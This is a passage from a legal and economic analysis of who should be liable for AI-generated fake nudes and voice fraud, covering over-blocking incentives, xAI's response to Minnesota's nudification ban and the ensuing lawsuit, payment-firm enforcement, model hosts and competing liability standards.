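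Copyright law also leads to wrongful removals. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright holder can ask an online platform to take down allegedly infringing material. Huang argues that platforms often comply just to avoid liability, because they don't receive the full benefit of the material. Hamdani adds that the Act largely protects a platform from claims by the user whose material it removed. A platform therefore risks far less by removing lawful material than by leaving infringing material up.

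If a video earns a platform $1 and checking a claim against it would cost $5, the platform will remove the video without checking the claim, even if nine out of ten such claims are wrong. It will probably check the claim if the video earns $500. Popular videos therefore get more careful treatment than obscure ones that may matter just as much to their makers.

A copyright holder identifies the item it objects to, but the developer of an image model usually has no complaint to examine when a request arrives and has to rely on its own filters. Still, a refused prompt is easier to replace than a closed bank account, so a wrongful refusal should usually do less harm than the mistakes in these precedents, although withdrawing a feature could do as much harm.

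### Where the loss was small

Most gatekeepers in these examples did not overreact. Four in five American employers reported none of the discriminatory practices, and GAO called the national-origin discrimination serious but not pervasive. The share of employers that discriminated ranged from 3% to 16% across areas and was higher where more Hispanic and Asian people lived. Employers who rarely met a doubtful case had less occasion to discriminate. The law also seemed to have slowed illegal immigration, so it had some benefit as well as harm.

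Two thirds of the universities in the Napster survey did not block it. As press interest grew, universities began to refuse the music industry's requests, citing concerns about censorship and academic freedom. They earned nothing from students' use of Napster, so the simple theory predicts that all of them would have blocked it. But bad publicity gave them a reason not to, which the theory's fixed fee does not account for.

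Newspapers are another exception. In Hamdani's account, publishers are strictly liable for defamatory stories by their reporters, but have less reason to over-censor because they receive most of the profit from a good story. A film studio that runs an image model for its own productions is similar because it loses the scene if its filter is too strict.

Some duties also put very little lawful use at risk, such as the duty to refuse requests for sexual pictures of young children or to reject uploads that match catalogued abuse images.

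### What xAI changed in Minnesota

In August 2026 Minnesota began enforcing a law against nudification tools, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. A provider that earned five cents per picture and expected the full penalty for any violation would refuse every request with a risk above one in ten million. That threshold is 2,000 times stricter than the right one in the earlier example.

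xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users in the state because it feared fines, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*. Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, describes what the company says it did. It disabled nudification for Minnesota users and added restrictions for them to Grok Imagine, its tool for making and editing images. It also reported an increase of more than 10% in moderation of their image-editing prompts.

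Disabling nudification removed little that xAI officially allowed, because its rules already prohibited users from undressing real people. The lawful losses came from the wider restrictions. xAI's complaint, quoted by MPR News (2026), listed satirical images, restored or animated family photographs, and creative projects. Its lawyers also argued that the law could reach some pictures made with the subject's consent.

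Most of those uses fall outside the law's definition. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a picture counts as nudified only if it realistically shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. A restored photograph of somebody's grandmother in a coat doesn't qualify. If xAI stopped making such pictures, it went well beyond what the law required, as Hamdani's theory predicts. But xAI was asking a judge to block the law, so it had a reason to emphasise the losses.

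The state replied that any financial harm to xAI was minor because the company could adjust its tool, and that xAI's evidence consisted of one declaration and a copy of a policy. This is a good answer on xAI's finances, but it doesn't address the loss to users, because a crude restriction can cost a company very little and still leave its customers with a much worse product.

The state also argued that xAI couldn't represent its users in court because it prohibits the pictures some of them want to make. xAI's interests do conflict with those users' interests. Hamdani's theory suggests they also conflict with those of lawful users, since xAI gains little from one more family photograph and could face a large penalty if it misjudges the request.

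The 10% figure is hard to interpret. If xAI had been blocking 50 of every 1,000 editing requests, a relative increase of 10% would raise that to 55, while an increase of ten percentage points would raise it to 150. Neither number would measure how many of the additional refusals were mistakes. To measure the lost lawful use, someone would have to examine a sample of the newly refused requests and compare it with refusals in other states over the same weeks.

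A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law on 2 October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). If fear of penalties caused the extra refusals, the refusal rate in Minnesota should fall back towards the rate elsewhere while the order lasts, although a cautious company might keep the limits until the case ends.

### Who would bear the losses

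Satirists would lose more than most users because their work often needs a recognisable person who hasn't agreed to appear. The simplest way for a developer to avoid liability is to refuse to generate realistic pictures of real people without their permission, as OpenAI's Sora 2 did at launch. A politician can then decide who may use the tool to mock him. If he refuses, the cartoonist loses a commission and the public misses a joke or criticism it would have seen for free.

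Artists who work with the nude figure face a similar problem with filters that react to bare skin. Minnesota's law exempts work that requires technical or artistic skill. That protects a painter or a skilled photo editor, but it may not help someone with an artistic idea who relies on a prompt because he can't draw. Large studios can negotiate a special service with a developer, while an individual subscriber usually has to accept the consumer version.

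A sex educator may need a picture of a breast examination or of how to use a condom. The people in it need not be real, so the risk of abuse is low, but a filter may block it because of its content. Much of the benefit goes to pupils and patients who pay neither the educator nor the developer. An educator who ran her own model might therefore undervalue the picture, and a developer that earns a few cents from it has even less reason to improve the filter.

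Voice cloning can be worth far more to a user than the fee she pays. A woman who has lost her voice to illness may want a synthetic copy made from old recordings. She can't read out the consent statement that a careful service requires, so a check designed to stop impostors would also stop her. Suppose the copy is worth $10,000 to her, a successful fraud would cost $20,000, and the service earns $5 from each clone. Under full strict liability, the service would turn her away if it put the risk of fraud above 1 in 4,000. For society as a whole, serving her would be worthwhile unless the risk was above 1 in 3.

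The service could accept a doctor's letter or a call with a relative instead of the spoken statement. A person would have to review each case, and that would probably cost more than $5. So a commercial provider may not offer this option unless the law requires it, a charity pays for it, or the provider values the goodwill.

Small open-source developers would face the widest gap between the harm they might pay for and the benefit they receive. Suppose a programmer gives away a model that 100,000 people each value at $20, and a few of them use it to make 50 abusive pictures that do $10,000 of harm each. Society is better off with the release, because it creates $2 million of value and $500,000 of harm, but the programmer earns nothing and could owe the $500,000.

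The developer's share of the benefit is zero, so a penalty reduced in line with that share would also be zero. Any larger penalty gives him a financial reason not to publish, and he can't publish the model and refuse only the risky requests. He might publish anyway out of conviction, or because the model helps him find a job. A large company that releases weights to attract developers to its paid services has more to gain and can more easily bear the risk.

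If a developer withheld a model, users' loss would depend on what else they could use. For ordinary still pictures, an older free model may do nearly as well. The loss would be greater for something that no company has a commercial reason to provide, such as a natural-sounding voice in a language with few speakers.

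## Which company in the supply chain to hold liable

Even if liability would prevent enough harm to outweigh the loss of lawful use, a legislator still has to decide who should bear it. Eight kinds of company or individual may have contributed to a single fake nude. The table, which covers only sexual images of real people, compares them by what each can see, what it can block, how easily wrongdoers can replace it, and what lawful use would stop if it refused. Developers have two rows because the comparison depends heavily on whether they host the model.

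| Company | What it can see | What it can block | How easily wrongdoers replace it | Lawful use its refusal would cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, hosted model | Every prompt, photograph and result | Single requests and accounts | Easily for still images, less so for video | Borderline requests |
| Developer, open weights | Nothing after release | Only the release | Easily, with an older model | Everything people would do with the model |
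| Fine-tuner | Its own training pictures | Its own derivative | Easily, once others know the method | Little, if the derivative is for nudity |
| Model host | Files, descriptions, sample pictures | Public access to one derivative | Fairly easily, with another host | Little, if it removes single files |
| App maker | Every photograph and request | Single requests | Very easily | Almost none at a nudification site |
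| App store | The app and its description | Installation on phones | Easily, with a website | Little for a nudification app, a lot for a chatbot |
| Payment firm | The merchant's name, trade and sales | The merchant's card income | With difficulty | Little at a nudification site, a lot at a mixed one |
| Cloud provider | The customer's account and traffic | A whole site | Fairly easily | Little at a nudification site, a lot at a mixed one |
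| Social platform | Finished posts and advertisements | Posts, accounts and advertisements | Easily, with private messages | Lawful posts that look abusive |

The operator of a nudification site is the easiest company in the supply chain to replace, though it seems the obvious one to hold liable because it sees every photograph and does hardly any lawful business. It also sells the abuse, which makes it a wrongdoer and not a gatekeeper. San Francisco has treated such operators as wrongdoers, and its city attorney had sued the people behind 22 of these tools by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). A useful gatekeeper is a company that the operator needs and that has other business to protect.

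Payment firms fit that description, although they never see the images. The developer of an open-weight model fits it badly, because it can refuse a user only by withholding the model from everyone. A model host had no part in making the model, but it can delete one model file and leave the others up.

The order changes for voice fraud, where the best candidate is the company that runs the cloning model, despite the limits of its checks. It is the only company in the chain that handles both the recording and the script. Payment firms are a worse choice because a fraudster who pays $5 for a clone is usually the customer of an ordinary voice company, and a payment firm can't cut off that company without also cutting off the audiobook publishers that use it.

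### What happened when banks closed spammers' accounts

The best evidence on payment firms comes from the trade in counterfeit drugs and software advertised by spam. A card payment involves the customer, the bank that issued her card, a card network such as Visa, the merchant, and the merchant's own bank, called the *acquiring bank*. If the merchant disappears, the acquiring bank has to cover refunds to the merchant's customers. Acquiring banks therefore charge risky merchants more and commonly hold back 10% of their revenue for 90 to 180 days.

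*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) builds on the team's earlier finding that three acquiring banks handled payments for the sites advertised in more than 95% of the spam they examined. A spammer could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but losing a bank could mean forfeiting hundreds of thousands of dollars in held-back revenue and spending weeks finding another.

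For *Priceless*, researchers followed 40 sales networks for two years, placing orders to see which bank received the payment. During that time, trademark owners began making test purchases and complaining to the card networks, which told the acquiring banks to act or face fines. In all but a few cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days. The table, calculated from the researchers' counts, shows what happened to a seller's next order after one of its accounts went out of use.

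| Next order | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

A seller usually lost its bank after a complaint, but most drug sellers stayed in business. They moved to another bank, and their next orders failed no more often than those of sellers who had received no complaint. Software sellers did much worse. Sixteen accounts is a small number, but posts on the sellers' own forums support the result. One member wrote in Russian that all the software networks had closed.

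McCoy and colleagues think the software campaign worked because it covered every network and pursued each new account. A bank that took on one of these sellers could expect the next complaint within weeks. The complaints about drugs were less thorough, and the drug market was larger and more profitable.

The surviving sellers found ways around the complaints. In 2010 about 10% of drug payments carried the wrong code for the merchant's trade, but over the last eight months of the study almost half did. One software network charged customers through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Because only a trademark owner could complain, two others stopped selling the complaining company's products and kept selling everyone else's. Some drug sellers demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, but this also drove customers away. One marketer reported that only about 10% of his orders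 were going through.

Specialist firms later took over the work of evading account closures. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a USENIX conference talk, describes firms that keep card payments open for counterfeiters and calls them essential to the counterfeiters' continued profits. The fees presumably reduce the sellers' profits, but the existence of these firms suggests that the 2012 results overstate what closing accounts would achieve now.

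### The companies behind nudification sites

Nudification sites rely on large companies for payments, verification and advertising as well as hosting and sign-in. Some of the 85 sites that Indicator studied in 2025 took card payments with the help of Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, either directly or through the intermediary Luxury Fintech. Of ten leading sites that Indicator sampled later, five used Cloudflare and six let users sign in with Google. X was selling one of them a blue verification badge. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 identical advertisements for such tools that reached British users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025.

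Some of these suppliers are easier to replace than others. A site that loses Google's sign-in button can ask for an email address, and a site that loses its server can rent another. Withdrawing the button won't close a site, but it is still worthwhile because it costs Google almost nothing and doesn't inconvenience lawful users. Losing card payments should hurt a site more, particularly if its customers are teenagers who don't own cryptocurrency.

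Operators of nudification sites disguise their sales. CBS News reported that Clothoff offered PayPal, credit cards and Google Pay, and that it and other sites sent the payments through sham shops that claimed to sell flowers or photography lessons. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) compared four payment pages with different web addresses. All four used the same template, and three named Golden Falcon as the copyright holder. One payment operation may therefore serve several nudification sites, which would make it a better target for liability than any single site.

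A site that sells fake nudes can hide its sales from a payment firm by charging cards through a sham flower shop, but an investigator can still find the shop by posing as a customer. She buys a few credits, which costs a few dollars, and sees which merchant charges her card. She doesn't have to make a picture. The trademark owners traced counterfeiters this way. The purchases have to be repeated, though, and the victims of fake nudes have no legal department like a software company's to make them. A public agency or a funded charity would probably have to do it.

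Payment firms already have rules they could apply. Chase (2022), an acquiring bank, lists pornography and non-consensual sexual behaviour among the violations that card networks monitor. It warns merchants that it will almost always have to close an account immediately over such a violation, and that it passes on any fines. For more than two decades, the FTC has brought cases against payment processors that helped fraudulent merchants. A duty to cut off nudification sites would therefore extend what these firms already do.

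Payment firms also refuse a lot of lawful business. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, notes that Amazon Pay prohibits sexually explicit material and that both Amazon Pay and Square prohibit "occult materials". Visa reserves the right to ban a merchant for any reason. A broad new liability would probably widen these bans, which can affect lawful content on sites with mixed uses, as when Civitai removed even innocent pictures of real people in 2025. A narrower duty to close a named merchant's account after a verified complaint would put much less lawful business at risk.

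App stores and advertising platforms can inspect what they approve, but they too have often acted only after an outsider complained. After Indicator reported on companion apps whose advertisements promised sexual images of "anyone you know", Apple removed two of the apps and Meta took down the advertisements, which had by then reached 2.5 million users in the European Union and Britain.

### Deterring what a company cannot see

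A company that can't see misconduct may still be able to deter it by threatening to exclude the people responsible. Wan makes this argument about credit card companies in *Monopolistic Gatekeepers' Vicarious Liability for Copyright Infringement*. The publisher Perfect 10 sued Visa because websites were selling stolen copies of its nude photographs and taking payment by card. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled for Visa. The majority agreed that refusing the payments would reduce sales, but called this "indirect economic pressure" rather than control over the infringement.

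Judge Kozinski dissented. He thought withdrawing a crucial service could work better than technical barriers, which people often get around. He also doubted that many customers would post a cheque to a distant country and wait days or weeks for pictures.

Wan agrees with him and proposes holding a provider of essential services liable if it can exclude wrongdoers, has market power and profits directly from the wrong. Market power matters because a merchant that can't replace Visa has a reason to behave even when nobody is monitoring a particular sale.

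The threat still has little effect on a merchant that expects never to be reported. Wan's proposed penalty partly deals with this by treating the first case as a warning. The card company would pay only nominal damages for a merchant's first infringement and full damages for the second. He expects card companies might respond by excluding merchants after one offence. The spam study suggests that this could work if somebody brought the first case against every merchant, but that sellers would move between banks if complaints were only occasional.

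Wan bases the liability on corrective justice rather than deterrence, because a card company can't supervise its merchants. Corrective justice here means that a company should not keep money it earned from a wrong done to someone else. This explains his third condition, which would exclude a free sign-in service and a programmer who gives a model away, because neither earns more when people misuse the product. But a legislator who cares mainly about prevention might still want Google to remove its sign-in button.

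A large market share doesn't give a company this power if customers have other adequate suppliers. Wan's counterexample is auditing, where the four biggest firms audited more than 78% of American public companies in 2005. A fraudulent company that all four refused could still hire a smaller firm. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, makes the related point that a client can respond to an auditor's refusal by switching to another auditor. So auditors, the standard example of gatekeepers, may be weak ones. Developers of hosted image models resemble auditors more than they resemble Visa, because a user whom every large chatbot refuses can still find a small website that accepts him.

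### Model hosts as moderators

Model hosts have to make judgements that social platforms don't. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, explain that a model is both content and a tool. It is content because it can memorise and reproduce its training material, which may make the host liable for that material. It is also a tool that people can use for research, satire or abuse. Its effects depend on what strangers later do with it, so a moderator will find it harder to judge by inspection than a photograph.

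One of their examples involves a text model but has the same supply chain as an image adapter. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a YouTuber and machine-learning researcher, further trained GPT-J, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI, on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's political board. His bot then posted more than 30,000 messages there. He uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it in a browser.

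EleutherAI could no longer do anything about the model, and Kilcher didn't want to. Hugging Face could act, but it had no policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the browser version and one-click installation. Staff eventually blocked access altogether. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

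Gorwa and Veale found that hosts were developing four main practices: licences, limits on access and use, automated moderation, and rules drafted in public. They judge these important but limited. For image models, access limits look the most useful of the four, because a teenager who could use a model through a browser demonstration may be unable to run it at home. Licences look less useful because they will seldom deter anonymous uploaders.

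Automated moderation is harder for models than for pictures because a host has to run a model to see what it produces. A host could generate a few test images from each popular upload, which would reveal most adapters built for nudity or for a particular face. It still couldn't tell whether the person depicted had consented, so it would need a simple rule, such as requiring proof of consent for any model of a real person.

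In 2023, regulation did not clearly cover companies that host models, because regulators had not considered tools when writing rules for online platforms, or hosts when writing rules for AI. Hosts are promising gatekeepers because they store the derivative models and can remove them individually. But people copied models to other hosts after Civitai's ban, which suggests that a duty would have to cover several hosts to achieve much.

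### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, explain when it makes economic sense to hold a platform liable for what its users do. They start with the user, who can usually prevent the harm at the lowest cost. He only has to refrain from uploading a fake sex video, while the platform has to pay for staff and software to find it. Like Kraakman, they turn to a third party when penalties on the wrongdoer fail, in this case because the user is anonymous, abroad or too poor to pay.

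The case for platform liability is strongest when the victim is an *involuntary bystander*, someone who is at risk whether or not they use the platform. Most victims of fake images are bystanders. A grandmother targeted by a voice scam isn't a customer of the cloning company either, but she is a customer of her bank, so the bank has a stronger commercial reason to protect her.

The last condition is that the company can prevent the harm at reasonable cost. Spier and Van Loo insist that courts should judge this by what a company could do, not by what it has done so far. Otherwise a company could avoid liability by never checking anything, as file-sharing developers did after *Napster*. They suggest that a platform whose software chooses what each user sees can add safety checks more cheaply than one that only stores files. X would then have a stronger duty over posts it recommends than a cloud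 provider has over files on its servers.

Their numerical example shows why the same damages work better for some companies than for others. A platform earns 10 from a user's content, other users gain 15 from it, and outsiders suffer 40 in harm. The harm exceeds the combined benefit of 25, so the platform should remove the content, and damages of 40 ensure that it does.

If the platform instead earns 30, the combined benefit is 45, which exceeds the harm of 40, so the content should stay. Damages of 40 would still lead the platform to remove it, because it would lose 10 by keeping it. Spier and Van Loo would subtract the other users' benefit of 15 from the harm and set damages at 25, so the platform would gain 5 by keeping the content.

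A court would hardly count an abuser's enjoyment of a fake nude as a benefit. If a service only makes fake nudes, there is almost no benefit to subtract from the damages, so imposing full damages is safe. Imposing them on a payment firm or cloud provider with many lawful customers is much riskier, because the company may drop a whole mixed-use site to avoid liability for a small part of it.

Spier and Van Loo would keep the wrongdoer primarily liable and make the platform pay whatever the wrongdoer can't. They call this *residual liability*. If a court awards a victim $100,000 and the user has $2,000, the platform owes $98,000. The user still has something to lose, and the platform has more reason to prevent abuse by users who can't pay. Their article concerns platforms that connect users with one another or with sellers. The reasoning extends easily to a hosted image model, but not to an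 open-weight developer that can't block anyone.

### When several companies could have stopped it

Holding several companies liable can prevent less abuse than holding one liable. Suppose the abuse does $1 million of harm a year without any filter, and a developer and an app maker could each install a filter that stops 80% of it for $450,000 a year. One filter is worth buying because it prevents $800,000 of harm. Adding a second would prevent only 80% of the remaining $200,000, or $160,000, which is less than the filter costs.

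If the law splits the damages equally, each company owes $500,000 when neither has a filter. Installing a filter costs a company $450,000 and reduces what it owes by $400,000, so neither installs one. If the filter costs $300,000, either company would buy it if it were sure the other would not, but each would be better off if the other bought it, so each has a reason to wait. A company that owed all the damages would buy the filter at either price.

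Overlapping duties can deny more lawful customers the services they need. If a developer, an app maker, a cloud provider and a payment firm each wrongly turn away 1% of lawful customers, and their mistakes are unrelated, almost 4% of those customers lose at least one service they need. The companies may also hinder one another. For example, a host that deletes a model as soon as it receives a complaint may destroy the records that would identify the uploader.

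Licensing lets a developer move its liability to a company that can't pay. Suppose an app is likely to cause $1 million of harm, and the developer licenses its model to an app maker with $50,000 in the bank. The app maker promises in the contract to cover any claims. If the law holds only the app maker responsible, victims can recover at most $50,000, and the developer can charge a higher fee because neither company will pay for the rest. The Tennessee plaintiffs claim that xAI licensed its technology to outside app makers, so this problem could arise in a real case.

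Van Loo describes one possible remedy. American regulators already require some large companies to police their business partners. Facebook must monitor outside app developers' privacy safeguards, and American Express must monitor independent debt collectors and call centres for deception. The large company writes a right of inspection into its contracts and stops dealing with partners that break the law. Van Loo does not endorse this approach outright, because it is new and gives private companies a regulator's power with little public scrutiny.

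This approach suits a developer that runs the model for its licensees, since the developer can inspect their requests and cut them off. It is far less useful for open weights, because a licensee with its own copy of the model can ignore the inspection clause.

A legislator could also make the companies *jointly liable*, so that a victim can collect the full award from any of them and leave that company to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court awards $100,000 and assigns 70% of the blame to the user, 25% to the app maker and 5% to the developer, and only the developer has money. The victim gets $100,000 under joint liability, but only $5,000 if each owes just its own share.

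Joint liability is much better for victims, and it stops a developer from gaining by licensing its model to a shell company with no assets. But the amount the developer pays then depends on whether the other liable companies can pay their shares. The same rule would let a victim pursue a payment firm for the full amount over a sale on which it earned a few cents. And if both companies can pay and expect to share the cost, each still has a reason to wait for the other to install a filter.

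The alternative is to assign each company a particular duty. A developer that hosts its own model would check requests, a model-sharing site would remove derivatives built for abuse, and a payment firm would close accounts after verified complaints. Each company would know its duty and could not excuse itself by blaming another. But a list of duties can leave gaps. For example, a rule about adapters that imitate real people would not cover apps that undress anyone from a single photograph.

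For image tools, assigned duties are probably the better starting point, because the companies in the chain can see and block very different things. Residual liability could then cover the licensing problem by making a hosted developer pay whatever its licensee owed but could not pay. The developer would therefore have a reason to ask for proof of insurance before supplying the model.

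## Which liability standard and penalty to choose

A legislature that makes developers liable for the images and recordings their users create still has to decide what a developer must have done wrong and how large the penalty should be. The table compares five possible standards.

| Standard | What the developer must do | What a court must find out | How it treats open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
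| Strict liability | Pay for every abusive picture, whatever precautions it took | Whether its model made the picture, and how much harm the picture did | The developer can limit its liability only by not publishing |
| Negligence | Take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent | What each precaution would have cost and prevented | Liability depends on the care it took before release |
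| Design defect | Avoid flaws that a safer, affordable design would have cured | Whether such a design existed | Liability depends on the file as released, unless later changes shift the blame |
| Knowledge | Act once it knows about abuse | What it knew, and when | Little effect, since it learns little and can't recall the file |
| Purpose | Not make or promote a tool for abuse | What the tool is for, judging by its design, advertising and use | General models escape, but adapters built for abuse don't |

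Strict liability and negligence can lead the same developer to install different filters. Suppose users of a hosted service would make 1,000 abusive pictures a year, each doing $10,000 of harm. A basic filter costs $2 million a year and stops 700 of them. A stricter setting stops another 200, but costs the developer $500,000 more and lawful customers $3.5 million in refused pictures. The basic filter is worth having because it prevents $7 million of harm for $2 million, but the stricter setting isn't, because it prevents a further $2 million of harm at a cost of $4 million.

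Under strict liability the developer will choose the stricter setting anyway, because spending $500,000 saves it $2 million in damages. Under negligence, a court that knew these figures would require only the basic filter, and a developer that had installed it would owe nothing for the 300 pictures that got through. This protects lawful customers but leaves 300 victims with a claim only against users who probably can't pay. Negligence also requires much more evidence. If the court underestimates how much the stricter setting would harm lawful customers, developers will block as much as they would under strict liability.

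Design-defect liability is close to negligence in practice, because courts commonly compare a product's risks with the cost of a safer design. But a court deciding a design-defect claim examines the product rather than the company's behaviour. A developer that ignored a year of complaints may have been negligent even if its model had no defect at launch.

A knowledge standard depends on what the developer has to know. Requiring knowledge of each abusive picture would be too narrow for an automated service, because nobody at the company sees most of the output, but every developer now knows that some users abuse its tool, so that test would be too broad. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, xAI says it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026. The company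 knows about abuse in general, but it was also acting on some of it.

A law can fall between these extremes. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission proposed to hold companies liable for supplying a tool if they know, or have reason to know, that customers will use it for impersonation fraud. "Reason to know" matters because a company that is liable only for what it actually knows has an incentive to avoid learning about misuse, as the file-sharing developers did after *Napster*. California's AB 621 makes digital service providers liable if they knowingly provide services to nudification tools, according to Indicator's *Musk sues Minnesota over synthetic nudes law*.

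A tool's intended purpose can differ from its main use. Indicator reports that AI Forensics put a dummy image generator, which never produced a picture, on Hugging Face. Of the roughly 1,000 requests it received, 60.6% were for fake nudes of people who hadn't consented. If an ordinary generator received the same mix, a court that considered only its intended purpose would clear the operator, while one that considered its main use might not.

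### The design standard in "Deepfake Liability"

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would treat a model as defective if people can use it to make sexual deepfakes of real people anonymously, immediately and untraceably. They suggest two main safeguards. A developer can make sexual pictures traceable by requiring accounts and adding a watermark that identifies the user. It can also keep identifiable people out of such pictures, for example by generating them only from text, not from uploaded photographs. A developer with reasonable safeguards of this kind would not be liable if someone still made an abusive picture.

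The article leaves unclear whether a developer needs both safeguards, since one passage has sexual output being traceable, not showing an identifiable person, "or possibly both". Traceability alone could be met by a developer whose model undressed thousands of people in pictures. Grok's users made their requests from identifiable accounts in January 2026 and carried on after Musk warned them. Keeping real people out of sexual pictures is the more useful safeguard, although a ban on uploads doesn't stop someone from typing the name of a celebrity whose face the model has learned.

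Besides proving that the design was bad, a victim would have to persuade the court that software is a product, since an influential American summary of the law defines a product as tangible property. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida accepted that an AI companion app was a product. The victim would also have to show that the developer owed her a duty even though she never used its model. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues think this is easy to show, because fake nudes are now so common that any developer can foresee them.

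The developer would argue that the user's decision to commit the abuse broke the chain of causation. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare the developer to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and remains liable if a child fires it. The comparison suits a nudification app better than a general image model, which most people use harmlessly.

Another obstacle is that product liability usually compensates emotional harm only when it follows a physical injury. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues argue that this limit exists to keep the number of claimants manageable, which is not a concern with a fake nude because it has one obvious victim. They accept that the alternative, letting the victim claim the developer's profits, is an extreme remedy. Its effect would depend on which profits counted. At five cents a picture, 3 million sexualised images bring in $150,000, while the profits of the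 whole product could be far larger. If a programmer gives a model away, there are no profits to claim.

European victims will have less trouble with the definition of a product, because the European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as one. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it would not cover a hobbyist who publishes a model for free.

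### Whether a licence should protect an open release

People can strip the safeguards out of a model once they have the file. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a court could exempt the original developer and hold the person who removed the safeguards liable. Alternatively, the court could find that the developer took enough care by releasing the model under a licence that forbids removing them, even if users ignored the licence.

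A licence that forbids users from removing safeguards might achieve little. Users of Stable Diffusion switched off its safety classifier. A clause forbidding this would have been easy to write and would have gone a long way towards meeting the proposed standard, but it would probably have stopped very few of them, because the company couldn't see who was breaking it.

The defence also removes the developer's reason to choose a safeguard that lasts. Two of the erasure methods described earlier looked about equally good at release, but one held up much better after harmless fine-tuning. With the licence defence, a developer could pick the less durable method and be equally safe in court.

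A licence is more useful against an identifiable business, because the developer can enforce it. A court could accept the defence for claims about such businesses, provided the developer acts when someone reports a violation. For other users, the court would do better to examine what the developer did before release, including whether it tested its safeguards after fine-tuning of the kind ordinary users do. Sometimes the court would find that no affordable precaution would have worked, and the developer would then owe nothing under negligence or design defect, however much abuse followed.

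### What Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits

Minnesota chose something close to pure strict liability. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" a picture or video, or from doing so on a user's behalf. It also prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. According to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*, no other state had banned the technology outright, though Texas and California had passed laws aimed at nudification operators.

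Minnesota's ban covers more than nudity. Its definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, groin and buttocks, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office told the court that the law covers pictures in which AI puts a fully clothed person in a Speedo. The ban would therefore cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January, which the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act probably does not cover.

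The text never mentions consent, so an app's owner breaks the law even when a woman asks the app to make a nude from her own photograph. The state replies that she can take a nude photograph instead. But Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, gave Indicator the example of closeted transgender people who want to see how their bodies might look after transition, and a camera can't show them that. On the other hand, leaving out consent makes the law easier to obey, because a developer can refuse every such request without checking whether the person pictured agreed.

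A developer that took precautions also has no defence. In OpenAI's tests, Sora 2's checks stopped 98.4% of sexual pictures of real people. A developer whose checks worked that well would still be liable for the other 1.6%.

The only exemption covers tools that require the user's "technical skill". *Nudification technology* (Davis and Pampuch, 2026), the state legislature's nonpartisan summary, describes this as substantial skill by a human creator who directs and controls the output. Painting a body in Photoshop would require that skill. Someone who installs an open-weight model, adds a nudity adapter and types a prompt needs skill to set up the software but very little to direct the output, so the exemption probably doesn't apply.

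It is harder to say who would be liable for that picture. The developer of the base model may still own the software even though it no longer controls the copy, and the law covers anyone who "owns or controls" a program. On a literal reading, the developer could owe a penalty for a picture that a stranger made at home. A court could avoid that result by deciding that a developer doesn't "allow" a use it can neither see nor stop. A website that distributes the adapter would have a weaker argument, because it can delete the file.

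### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. In his *Order* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested to him that the harm was not immediate. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the US Justice Department then filed in support of xAI.

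On 4 September Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law until the end of the case. He relied on xAI's failure to show irreparable harm and on his finding that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

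Neither order decided whether the law is constitutional. In September, Frank wrote that the constitutional issues "deserve, and will receive, full consideration", according to Gizmodo, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss xAI's chance of winning. The state's victories are therefore not authority for holding developers strictly liable.

xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts usually consider an appeal's prospects before granting such an order, so this is a good sign for xAI, but nobody outside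 the court can tell which argument persuaded the judges. The appeal was still pending on 4 November, when Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, described it as a case that may soon clarify some of the constitutional limits on regulating AI.

### What state of mind the First Amendment requires

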